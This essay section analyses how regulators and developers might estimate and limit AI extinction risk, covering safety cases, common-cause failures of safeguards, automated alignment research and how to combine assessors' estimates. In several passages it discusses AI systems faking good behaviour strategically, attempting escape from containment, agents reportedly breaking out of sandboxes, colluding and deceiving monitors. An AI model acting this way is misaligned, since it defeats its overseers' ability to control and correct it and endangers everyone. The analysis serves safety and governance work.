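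The value of evidence from earlier systems also depends on how much changes when an AI becomes capable of killing everyone. If the first such AI is only slightly more capable than an earlier one, evidence from the earlier system should mostly still apply where the danger comes from clumsiness or from flaws that grow gradually. There is much less reason to expect this where an AI has been behaving well for strategic reasons, because a small increase in capability could turn a hopeless rebellion into a promising one, and the AI's behaviour could then change completely.

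### The chance that the argument is wrong

If tests cannot establish a very low risk, a developer may offer an argument for one instead. It might rest on a theory of how the AI works, or on a calculation that several safeguards would all have to fail. But the argument itself could contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg deal with this possibility in *Probing the Improbable* by splitting the probability of a disaster *X* into two parts:

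P(*X*) = P(*X* | sound) × P(sound) + P(*X* | flawed) × P(flawed).

The total risk is the risk if the safety argument is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by how likely that case is. Suppose a developer argues that the risk of extinction is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1% if it did. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, and the total can't be lower than that, however small the risk is if the argument is sound. A regulator who accepted the developer's figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 10,000.

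In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had assumed were isolated broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone.

A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If the safety arguments for the Brookhaven collider had contained a mistake, a physicist might still have put the risk of disaster at far below 1%. Many people would put the risk from a superintelligence without a sound safety argument much higher. If it is 10%, close to the median answer in the latest survey of AI researchers, the floor in the example rises to 10⁻⁴. For someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, the floor is almost 10⁻³.

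People who disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is will therefore disagree about the remaining risk, even if they accept the same safety argument. If the risk of extinction is 1% when the argument is flawed, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in a million to meet a limit of one in 100 million. Few people could claim that for any long argument about a new technology. Even the able physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider made a serious mistake in their first published reassurances.

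A second argument can lower the floor. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is 1% when both are flawed, the floor drops to 10⁻⁸. But if the second argument has a 10% chance of being flawed when the first one is, perhaps because the same team made the same assumption in both, the floor drops only to 10⁻⁶.

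Software engineers have studied the same difficulty. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, refer to "the inevitability of uncertainty" about whether a claim of reliability is true. For example, an expert might be 99% confident that a system's chance of failure is below one in 100,000. If she can't say how likely failure is when that claim is wrong, a cautious assessor has to allow for certain failure in that case. The overall chance of failure could then be slightly above 1%, about a thousand times the figure in her claim. Raising her confidence in the claim to 99.9% would reduce this upper limit more than tightening the claim to one in a million while remaining 99% confident.

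A developer whose argument already gives a very low risk should therefore spend its effort on checking the argument, because reducing the first part of the formula further makes almost no difference once the second part is larger.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries set out their arguments that a system is safe in a safety case. A case usually starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A critic can then see which claims the conclusion depends on and challenge the weakest.

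That structure also makes the uncertainty easier to calculate. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. The developer's case therefore has about a 10% chance of failing to support its conclusion, though this isn't the same as a 10% chance of disaster.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments that an advanced AI is safe into four categories. Each is harder to make for an AI powerful enough to stop every rival.

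| Argument | Claim about the AI | Difficulty with a very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | An AI that can stop every rival has the necessary power |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it if it tried | People and weaker AI systems must contain a stronger one |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but would not | Testers have mostly seen it in situations where it could not succeed |
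| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | Somebody first has to show that the adviser is credible |

Developers can support the argument from inability with ordinary tests. If an AI repeatedly fails at the steps it would need for a takeover, even when testers help it, it is probably unable to carry one out. This is good evidence for weak systems, provided they aren't failing on purpose. As AI becomes more capable, it stops failing these tests, and developers then have to rely on arguments from control or trustworthiness, for which the evidence is weaker.

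Nuclear engineers can also list most of the ways a reactor might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes how the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. This method assumes that engineers can identify the main kinds of failure beforehand. AI systems work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error, so an assessor could give every listed failure a correct probability and still leave out the most important one.

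*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledged that more work was needed before such cases could substantially inform decisions about AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in the versions that alignment researchers have developed since. A document can be structured as a safety case and still contain weaker evidence than the safety case for an aircraft.

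OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI becomes more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability, which makes it hard to assess as rigorously as a reactor or an aircraft. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only training, not deployment inside or outside the company.

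The documentation covers three kinds of safeguard: training the model to behave as intended, containing it in a secure environment, and monitoring what it does. A Chinese news report on the guidelines, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes several checks on the safety case. A team member who did not write the case must look for flaws in it, assess the risk independently, and present the results in a written dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If a problem found later, such as a new security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

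These are sensible ways to lower the chance of a flawed argument. If a first draft has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw and the dissenter finds nine flaws in ten, the chance falls to about 0.1%, which also lowers the floor. But the flaws she is most likely to miss are the ones everyone else at the company misses. Her independent estimate of the risk is also useful. If the training team puts the risk at one in a million and she puts it at one in 1,000, the senior leaders know not to rely on either.

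Mowshowitz thinks that fully implementing the guidelines would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about an approach based on listing risks. He also proposes counting an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts a forbidden action, even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up for strategic reasons.

His proposal would give assessors much more data. If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 escape attempts, a developer that records only successful escapes will see about one for every hundred attempts. It could go a year without an escape and conclude that the model is safe, although the model had tried to escape fifty times. A record of those attempts would show that safety depended almost entirely on containment. It would also give an early warning if a new model tried more often than the old one.

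### What "low" and "very low" could mean

Developers often summarise the evidence in words. Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for its model Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. A regulator cannot compare these ratings with a numerical limit until she knows which event and period they cover and what probability each word stands for. Risk from misalignment can include much smaller harms than extinction, so even a precise figure for it might not measure extinction risk.

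In ordinary use, phrases like "very unlikely" and "very low" can refer to very different levels of risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns fixed probability ranges to such phrases, uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. A 10% risk of extinction would mean 800 million expected deaths. An aviation engineer might call a risk "very low" only if it is below one in a million, a limit 100,000 times lower.

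The evidence needed for each meaning differs just as much. A developer could support the looser meaning with 29 independent tests without failure, if the tests resembled the dangerous situation. The stricter meaning would require three million such tests, or an argument that was extremely unlikely to be flawed. A regulator who learned only that a model had passed its tests could not tell which meaning the developer had justified.

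The change from "very low" to "low" means that Anthropic judged the newer model to be riskier, but not necessarily that the model behaved worse. As models become more capable, developers can rely less on the argument from inability, so a cautious assessor should raise the rating even if the test results stay the same. The two ratings don't show whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

A developer can have good reasons for describing a risk in words rather than numbers. A figure such as 0.03% would suggest a precision that nobody has, and people might quote it without its assumptions. A range avoids most of this problem. Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling describes a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors place a risk in a band and record their assumptions and uncertainty. If Anthropic defined "very low" as between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 for a stated event and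 year, critics could ask whether the evidence justified even the upper end. They could also see that a risk labeled "very low" might be 100 times higher than a limit of one in 100,000 allows.

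## Why lowering the risk is harder in some parts of the range than in others

The work needed to make an AI system safe enough to launch may depend on how dangerous it is to begin with. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that nearly all the work goes into making extinction less than nearly certain, and that getting the risk below 5% would then probably take "only slightly more effort". Safety engineers usually expect the opposite. They find it fairly easy to fix a machine that fails one time in ten, and very hard to improve one that fails only once in a million uses.

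Yudkowsky expects a sudden improvement because he thinks researchers are missing a few simple ideas. He draws a comparison with neural networks, in which each artificial neuron applies a fixed function to its input. Most early networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that works badly in networks with many layers. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. It is simpler and works much better, yet researchers took decades to discover it and recognise its value. Yudkowsky fears that people will build the first dangerous AI with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids. With the equivalent of ReLU, they could go from methods that almost always fail to methods that mostly work.

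Soares drew a comparison with a probabilistic circuit, which uses random numbers and so sometimes gives a wrong answer. He is correct that a circuit that is right 51% of the time is easy to improve, but the reason is hard to apply to AI.

### Improving a circuit that is right 51% of the time

An engineer can run the circuit many times and take the most common answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers, each run is right with probability *p*, and the runs err independently. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the number of runs she needs is about

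2.7 × *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − ½)².

That is 65 runs if the circuit is right 60% of the time, and about 6,800 if it is right 51% of the time. The 51% circuit needs roughly a hundred times as many because its advantage over guessing is only a tenth as large. A computer can still run a small circuit 6,800 times in a moment, so the improvement from 51% to 95% is easy. She can also go further:

| Chance that the majority is wrong | Runs of a 51% circuit |
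|---|---|
| 5% | 6,800 |
| 0.5% | 16,600 |
| 0.05% | 27,100 |
| 0.005% | 37,800 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate takes about 10,000 more runs. Reaching an error rate of one in a million takes about 56,000 runs, more than eight times as many as reaching 5%. So even in Soares's example, most of the runs needed to reach a very low error rate come after the rate has fallen to 5%.

Majority voting also makes 50% a turning point. If a circuit is right only 49% of the time, voting makes it less reliable, and the majority of 6,800 runs is wrong about 95% of the time. Extinction risk has no such turning point, because nobody can launch an AI in thousands of worlds and keep the most common outcome. An AI with a 49% chance of causing extinction is therefore almost as dangerous as one with a 51% chance.

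### What repetition can and cannot reduce

A team can still repeat some of its work before the launch. Whether that helps depends on where the risk comes from.

Suppose the Red team trains its AI from random starting values, half of which produce a safe system and half a lethal one. The Blue team relies on a theory of alignment that has a 50% chance of being correct. If the theory is wrong, every system the Blue team trains is lethal. Both teams face a 50% risk, and both have a test that passes every safe system and catches 90% of lethal ones.

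For either team, a system that passes on the first attempt has about a 9% chance of being lethal. If the Red team's system fails, the team can train another from new starting values. It will need about two attempts on average to get one that passes, and the risk at launch will still be about 9%. If the Blue team's system fails, the team's theory must be wrong, so every later attempt will be lethal too. If the Blue team kept training until a system passed, a lethal one would eventually pass by luck, and the team's overall risk would return to 50%.

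Repetition reduces the Red team's risk because that risk comes from chance differences between runs. It cannot reduce the Blue team's risk, which comes from doubt about whether the method works at all. The Blue team needs a better theory, or the discipline to stop after the first failed test.

Voting between AI systems has the same weakness. If each of 65 systems had an independent 60% chance of being safe, the safe ones would be in the majority about 95% of the time. But if the systems shared a method with a 60% chance of working, they would all be safe or all be lethal, and voting would be no better than relying on a single system. Even if the failures were independent, about 26 of the 65 systems would be lethal, and they might not accept the result, whereas a circuit's wrong answer has no effect once the other circuits outvote it.

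Soares says only that a barely safe AI is "a bit like" such a circuit, so these differences do not refute him. He could reasonably say that a team able to build a useful superintelligence with even odds of survival must already have solved the deepest problems, and that the remaining risk would come from ordinary faults. That may be true, but the success of voting in circuits does not support the claim that the remaining faults would be ordinary.

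The claim is harder to believe because Yudkowsky also thinks that, in a field as treacherous as alignment, a scheme that looked certain to work, even to him, might have about a 50% chance of working in practice. A team with such a scheme would see nothing left to fix. To cut the risk of failure from 50% to 5%, it would have to find mistakes that nobody had noticed, and there is no obvious reason why that should take only slightly more effort.

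### If one idea is missing

If the danger comes mainly from one missing idea, the risk stays near certainty until somebody finds that idea, then drops suddenly. Years of work might produce no visible progress and still end in success. This fits Yudkowsky's comparison with ReLU, and it means that reaching 5% is little harder than reaching any other level below certainty.

It fits less well with his view that superintelligence brings many separate problems, several of which could be fatal. Suppose there are twenty, and a team has the same independent chance of mishandling each. If that chance is 50%, humanity's chance of surviving all twenty is about one in a million. To raise the chance of survival to 50%, the team has to cut its failure rate on each problem to 3.4%, a fifteenfold improvement. Raising it to 95% requires a failure rate of 0.26%, a further thirteenfold improvement. Cutting the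 risk from 50% to 5% then looks about as hard as cutting it from near certainty to 50%, unless one discovery, such as a reliable way to read an AI's aims, solves most of the problems together.

### If equal effort changes the odds equally

Yudkowsky has also described survival with a logistic success curve, which is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. On this curve, each unit of effort divides the odds of extinction by the same number. Dividing the odds by ten lowers a 50% risk far more than a risk near 0% or 100%, so the same work saves far more expected lives in the middle. Yudkowsky says this is partly why he worked hardest when he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of survival.

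A team's starting point on the curve may depend on how new its technology is. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, MIRI's dialogue about making systems robust, one character calls it "serious business" when a system is so novel that its builders have to invent their own best practices. Builders of the first superintelligence would be in that position.

The curve becomes a straight line when the risk is expressed in log-odds, so the distances below are proportional to the effort required. The distances are larger in natural logarithms than in base ten, but their proportions are the same.

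| Reduction in risk | Odds of extinction divided by | Distance in log-odds (base ten) | Distance in log-odds (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% to 50% | 999 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 50% to 5% | 19 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 5% to one in a million | About 53,000 | 4.7 | 10.9 |

Getting from 50% to 5% would be easier than getting from 99.9% to 50%, but still substantial, taking about 43% as much effort. It would take only a tenth as much effort as the work before it if humanity's initial chance of survival were about one in six trillion. If a regulator set the limit at one in a million, more than half of the effort needed to get there from 99.9% would come after the risk reached Yudkowsky's figure of 5%.

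### If each tenfold cut costs more than the last

Reliability engineers usually expect each tenfold cut in risk to take more work than the one before. They remove the common faults first, because those show up quickly. The remaining faults are rarer and take many more runs to find, so progress slows even if they are no harder to repair.

Suppose a team needs one year to reduce the risk from 50% to 5%, and each further tenfold cut takes twice as long as the last. The risk would reach 0.5% two years later and 0.05% four years after that. Reducing it from 5% to five in a million would take 30 years.

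This picture and Yudkowsky's can both be right, because they mostly concern different ranges of risk. No aircraft maker starts with a design that crashes on 999 flights out of 1,000, so engineering experience is little help in judging how hard it is to escape near-certain disaster. Yudkowsky makes no claim about how hard it is to get from 5% to one in a million. The risk might fall suddenly from near certainty to a few percent and then very slowly. Someone applying Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would care mainly about the slow decline, even if Yudkowsky were right about the sudden drop.

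### If several safeguards can fail together

Additional effort may also stop reducing the risk. Engineers often use defence in depth, which means protecting a dangerous system with several safeguards, each meant to be sufficient if the others fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail in the same circumstances, the probability is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

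A single common cause of failure can undo most of the benefit of using several safeguards, even when they are otherwise independent. In the right-hand column below, each safeguard still has a 10% chance of failing, but there is also a 1% chance that one event defeats all of them, such as an AI deceiving every monitor.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 1% common cause |
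|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 1% |

After the third safeguard, adding more barely lowers the risk, because the common cause keeps it from falling below 1%. The team can get below that only by making the common cause less likely. Halving the chance of that event would reduce the risk far more than adding another hundred safeguards of the same kind. A developer who simply multiplied the safeguards' failure rates together would miss this limit and report a risk that was too low by a factor of 100 million.

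### Do alignment methods fail together?

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods and seven conditions under which such methods might fail. One is that people are unwilling to spend the money or give up the performance that the method requires. Others include very rapid gains in ability, collusion between AI systems, and an AI learning early in its training to fake good behaviour.

They found that the methods that fit most easily into current training share the most ways of failing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method today, people rate an AI's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. A variant replaces the human raters with another AI. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. All three could fail if the AI's abilities jump, if it becomes deceptive early, or if checking its work is as hard for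 people as doing it. None of them specifically protects against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes an AI behave badly in many unrelated areas. A developer that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent methods would provide.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's deceptions. But the two systems might collude, or argue at a level the judge couldn't follow. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns in a neural network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. This method doesn't depend on a human judge and isn't vulnerable to collusion, but an AI that was already deceptive might trick the researchers.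 Dung and Mai think combining the two methods would cover almost all of the seven conditions, if somebody can make debate work in leading systems.

The remaining gap is dangerous generalisation, in which an AI behaves well in training but differently in unfamiliar situations. Every method examined is vulnerable to this except Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own. Such a system would probably be less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future, so companies would have little incentive to choose it. Dangerous generalisation is therefore a plausible common cause of failure across the other methods. It is particularly worrying for extinction risk because an AI that could really take over the world would be in a situation it had never met in training.

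A regulator can't use this analysis to determine how high the floor is. Dung and Mai describe it as highly exploratory and give no probabilities. Two methods that could fail under the same condition will not necessarily fail on the same occasion. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and containment, which may be more independent of training methods. They note that some of the seven methods are hard to combine. Debate, for example, assumes that an AI acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but today's systems learn most of their abilities first.

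The advice about research priorities is useful even without those numbers. If a developer's existing method fails 10% of the time, adding a new method that fails in half of those cases would reduce the risk to 5%. Adding a much cruder method that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, would reduce it to 3%. The crude method might look too unreliable to be worth developing if it were judged alone.

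### Other views of where the difficulty lies

Christiano put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at only about 50%, even with no effort at prevention. He therefore starts below the stretch near 99.9%, where Yudkowsky thinks lowering the risk is hardest.

Christiano also expected much less from additional effort than Yudkowsky does once the risk is low. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he began with a risk of about 10% and suggested that it might fall to 5% if the work went really well, so that many people understood the problem, had a good theoretical picture of it, and knew more about whether it was real. That would divide the odds of disaster by about two. Yudkowsky thinks a team could go from 50% to 5%, dividing the odds by 19, with only slightly more effort than it had already made. Christiano was speaking loosely in an interview, but he clearly did not expect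 the last few percentage points to disappear easily. He still considered the work worthwhile. A person who contributed a thousandth of the improvement would lower the risk by one in 20,000, saving an expected 400,000 lives among eight billion people.

In 2025, Greenblatt sorted the possible responses to misalignment into Plans A to D. They range from a strong international agreement that gives researchers years of extra time to a few worried employees at a company that mostly ignores the danger. He expects the risk to be higher when there is less political will to act. On this view, the effort that matters most may have little to do with finding new alignment methods, because the same method could leave a low risk if researchers had five years to check it and a high risk if they had five weeks.

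Political effort could follow any of the same curves. A treaty might do little until the last major power signs it and then lower the risk abruptly, as finding a missing idea could. Christiano is cautious about relying on such a change. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that a strong consensus about the danger probably won't form until AI poses a meaningful annual risk of catastrophe, and that the world might respond unproductively even then.

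Anthropic treats the difficulty of alignment as unknown and has planned for everything from easy to practically impossible. That uncertainty sets another floor on the overall risk. Suppose three cases are equally likely: alignment is easy and the risk is 1% whatever anyone does, alignment is hard and the risk is 50%, or alignment is practically impossible and the risk is 99%. The average risk is 50%. If excellent research cut the risk in the hard case from 50% to 5%, the average would still be 35%, because the risk in the impossible case would remain 99%.

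Further work on the same methods could not lower the average risk below about 33%, but finding out which case is real could. A developer that recognised the impossible case and refused to launch would face an average risk of 3% in the other two cases. For someone unsure how hard alignment is, learning that it is too hard may therefore be more useful than improving the methods further.

### What automated researchers have fixed

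In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how quickly AI agents could reduce ten alignment failures that existing tests can measure. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt).

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the earlier research, proposed training methods and wrote the code. Each method could train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and combined the results into a total, which was zero if the model failed to improve on any one of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and did not let the agents copy good behaviour from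 a stronger AI.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their best method also improved a benchmark they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The models also behaved better in almost all audits, in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour in multi-turn conversations. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

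Chen and colleagues also asked a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had brought the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples.

These results support Christiano's expectation that AI can be useful for alignment research before it can overpower humanity. They also look more like a gradual curve than a step, because scores rose over many attempts and the agents mostly refined known types of method instead of discovering an equivalent of ReLU.

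But the improvements are in the upper part of the range, where failures are common. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. If a failure occurred in 40% of cases, closing 29% of the gap would leave it occurring in about 28%. That is useful progress, but it is very little evidence about whether anyone could lower the risk from 5% to one in a million.

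The AI being aligned also changes while the work goes on. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, so researchers would need many long and expensive runs to study them. Alignment could then improve more slowly than the AI's abilities. If safety work divided the odds of extinction by three each year while greater abilities multiplied them by four, a 5% risk would rise to about 18% in five years, even though the safety work succeeded every year. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly deceptive, which suggests that a newer model can be worse in some respects.

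### Failures that nobody has observed

The agents succeeded because somebody had already identified each failure and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to improve against when a failure is unknown or too rare to measure. Some failures may have seemed too minor in weak models to justify a test but could become dangerous in stronger ones. Even for known failures, the choice of tests mattered, because the result did not generalise when the agents worked to improve a single benchmark.

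Suppose a system has a 20% risk of causing extinction, half from failures that researchers can measure and half from failures they have never seen. Removing 90% of the measured risk would lower the total to 11%. Removing all of it would still leave 10%, even though the test results would look almost perfect.

Fixing a visible failure can make a hidden one worse. Dung and Mai worry that training based on representation engineering might teach a system to deceive more effectively instead of making it honest. In either case, the developer would detect fewer lies. The conversational audits and the benchmark that Chen and colleagues kept from their agents offer some protection, since a method that merely exploited the original tests would probably do badly on them. But neither can reveal an AI that behaves well until it has a real chance of taking power.

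Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new AI failures. It would learn from earlier generations of AI to predict which problems appeared next, given what researchers knew at the time, and would then predict the next generation's problems. This could work for failures that develop from earlier ones, but the model would have little relevant data on the failures that matter most to Yudkowsky, because no earlier AI has been able to kill everyone.

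Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if none of them was trying to sabotage it. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

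The agents may also make the same mistakes, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is secretly pursuing its own aims. Agents then write ten reassuring papers, each of which would halve the odds if it were independent. Together they would reduce her estimate to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how AI systems behave, with a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten papers would be reassuring even if the system were pursuing its own aims. Her estimate should then be about 9%, and a hundred more papers built on the same assumption would still leave it at about 9%.

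Like Yudkowsky, Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on later experiments to expose a bad assumption, because a developer might launch a misaligned AI first. They suggest, among other things, having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people could check closely. With fewer studies, reviewers would have a better chance of noticing an assumption that all the studies share.

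## Deciding whether the target is met, and who decides

Suppose a regulator has set a 10% limit on the risk that a new AI system will cause extinction, and three assessors have examined the system. One puts the risk at 0.1%, another at 5% and the third at 60%. All three are competent and have seen the same evidence, and further discussion has not brought their estimates closer. Whether the system meets the limit depends on how the regulator uses the three estimates.

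| Rule | Figure to compare with 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds | About 4% | Meets the limit |
| Middle estimate | 5% | Meets the limit |
| Plain average | About 22% | Misses the limit |
| Most pessimistic assessor | 60% | Misses the limit |

To find the geometric mean, the regulator converts the estimates into odds, multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(1/999 × 1/19 × 3/2)^⅓ ≈ 0.043.

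These odds correspond to a probability of about 4.1%. She would get the same answer by averaging the three log-odds.

### Choosing between the averages

The plain average is correct if one of the three assessors is right and the regulator has no idea which. Each estimate is then equally likely to be the true risk, so the overall chance of extinction is about 22%.

The plain average is a better choice here than the geometric mean. The geometric mean makes more sense when the assessors are all measuring the same thing and are as likely to overstate the true odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold, because their errors then tend to cancel out on the log-odds scale. But the most pessimistic assessor's odds are about 1,500 times the most optimistic assessor's, which looks more like a disagreement about how AI works than like measurement error.

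The optimist also has more influence on the geometric mean, and the pessimist has more on the plain average. If the optimist lowered her estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the plain average would hardly move, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.4%. If she said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others thought. The plain average, however, stays at 20% or more if one of the three estimates is 60%. This bias towards the pessimist is safer, because delaying a useful system through overconfident pessimism is less harmful than risking human extinction through overconfident optimism.

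Neither average protects the regulator from a badly chosen panel. If the developer could nominate four more assessors who all estimated the risk at 0.1%, the plain average would drop to 9.4%, and the system would meet the limit without any new evidence.

Even the order of the calculation can matter. Suppose the system passes a test that divides the odds of extinction by ten. If the regulator averages the three assessors' estimates and then applies the result, she gets a risk of 2.7%. If each assessor revises her own estimate before the regulator averages them, she gets 4.5%. The first answer is correct if the assessors started out equally likely to be right, because the pass counts against the pessimist, who had thought it less likely than the others did, and the three should no longer have equal weight. With a limit of 4%, the system could launch under the first method but not the second.

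### Upper bounds and the most pessimistic assessor

An assessor's best estimate of a system's extinction risk may be 5%, even though she can't rule out 20%. The system passes a 10% limit if the regulator uses best estimates and fails if the regulator uses upper bounds, as Kent recommended for the collider. Using upper bounds gives the developer a reason to investigate further. If better tests narrowed the range to between 2% and 8%, the system would pass even if the best estimate stayed at 5%. If only the best estimate counts, the developer gains nothing from narrowing the range and might prefer not to investigate.

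A regulator could also follow the most pessimistic credible assessor. This is sensible when one person may have noticed a flaw that everyone else missed. But a larger panel is more likely to include someone who is badly mistaken. If each of twenty assessors has an independent 10% chance of greatly overestimating the risk, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. The rule also shifts the argument to who counts as credible. Including Yudkowsky would mean that no superintelligence passes for the foreseeable future, but leaving him out would exclude someone who has worked on the problem for decades.

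A regulator could reduce this difficulty by asking each assessor beforehand what evidence would change her estimate. If the developer then produced the evidence a pessimist had named and her estimate didn't change, the regulator would have a fair reason to give that estimate less weight.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the limit is 10%, and the evidence shows only that the risk is between 1% and 30%. The developer may not launch if it has to show that the system meets the limit, but the regulator cannot stop the launch if she has to show that the system exceeds it.

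For ordinary products, the burden of proof decides only the doubtful cases. For superintelligence, it might decide almost every case, because testing cannot establish that the risk of extinction is very low, and nobody can demonstrate that it is high without a disaster. If a government set a limit of one in a million, requiring regulators to prove each violation would in practice leave it with no limit, while requiring developers to prove compliance would be close to a ban until the science improved.

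The case for making developers prove that a system meets the target is that they know most about their systems, they choose to create the danger, and a mistaken launch cannot be reversed. One objection is that a foreign rival may not have to prove anything, but this is weaker where one authority governs every developer. Another is that while developers gather proof, people will die of diseases that a safe system could have cured. This objection holds even under a single authority, but it supports a higher risk limit more than it supports letting developers launch when nobody knows the risk.

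### Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company base its decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use its limit on risk as one input among others when setting those thresholds.

A developer might accept at most a 1% risk of an AI takeover. Its analysts conclude that a model could take over only if it could copy itself to outside computers, and that a model with this ability would have a 20% chance of taking over if nothing stopped it. The safeguards must therefore stop at least 95% of takeovers. The developer can now express its target without mentioning takeover risk, as a rule that it will not deploy a model that can copy itself to outside computers unless the safeguards work at least 95% of the time.

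Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, call the measure of the model's abilities a key risk indicator and the measure of the safeguards a key control indicator. Once a developer has set the acceptable risk and the level of ability, it can work out how effective the safeguards must be. If the acceptable risk were 1% and a later model had a 40% chance of taking over without safeguards, the safeguards would have to work 97.5% of the time. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice a developer may have to limit the model's abilities instead. If its safeguards worked only 90% of the time, the developer in this example could not deploy a model with more than a 10% chance of taking over without them.

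The rule can allow too much risk if the analysis behind it is wrong. If the analysts should have said 60% instead of 20%, the developer would be taking a 3% risk while following its rule exactly, and the test results would look just as good. Critics could challenge the 20% if the developer published it along with the 1% limit, but they couldn't tell from the rule alone how much risk it was meant to allow.

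A written limit also lets a company replace an outdated safeguard without changing how much risk it accepts. Some industries use criteria without a number, such as keeping a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" or using the best available technology. For extinction risk, these criteria would also need a numerical maximum, because a system with a 20% risk that nobody could practicably reduce might otherwise meet them.

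### What developers have adopted

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Under the agreement, they could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or in other ways. Most of the companies that set thresholds used capabilities.

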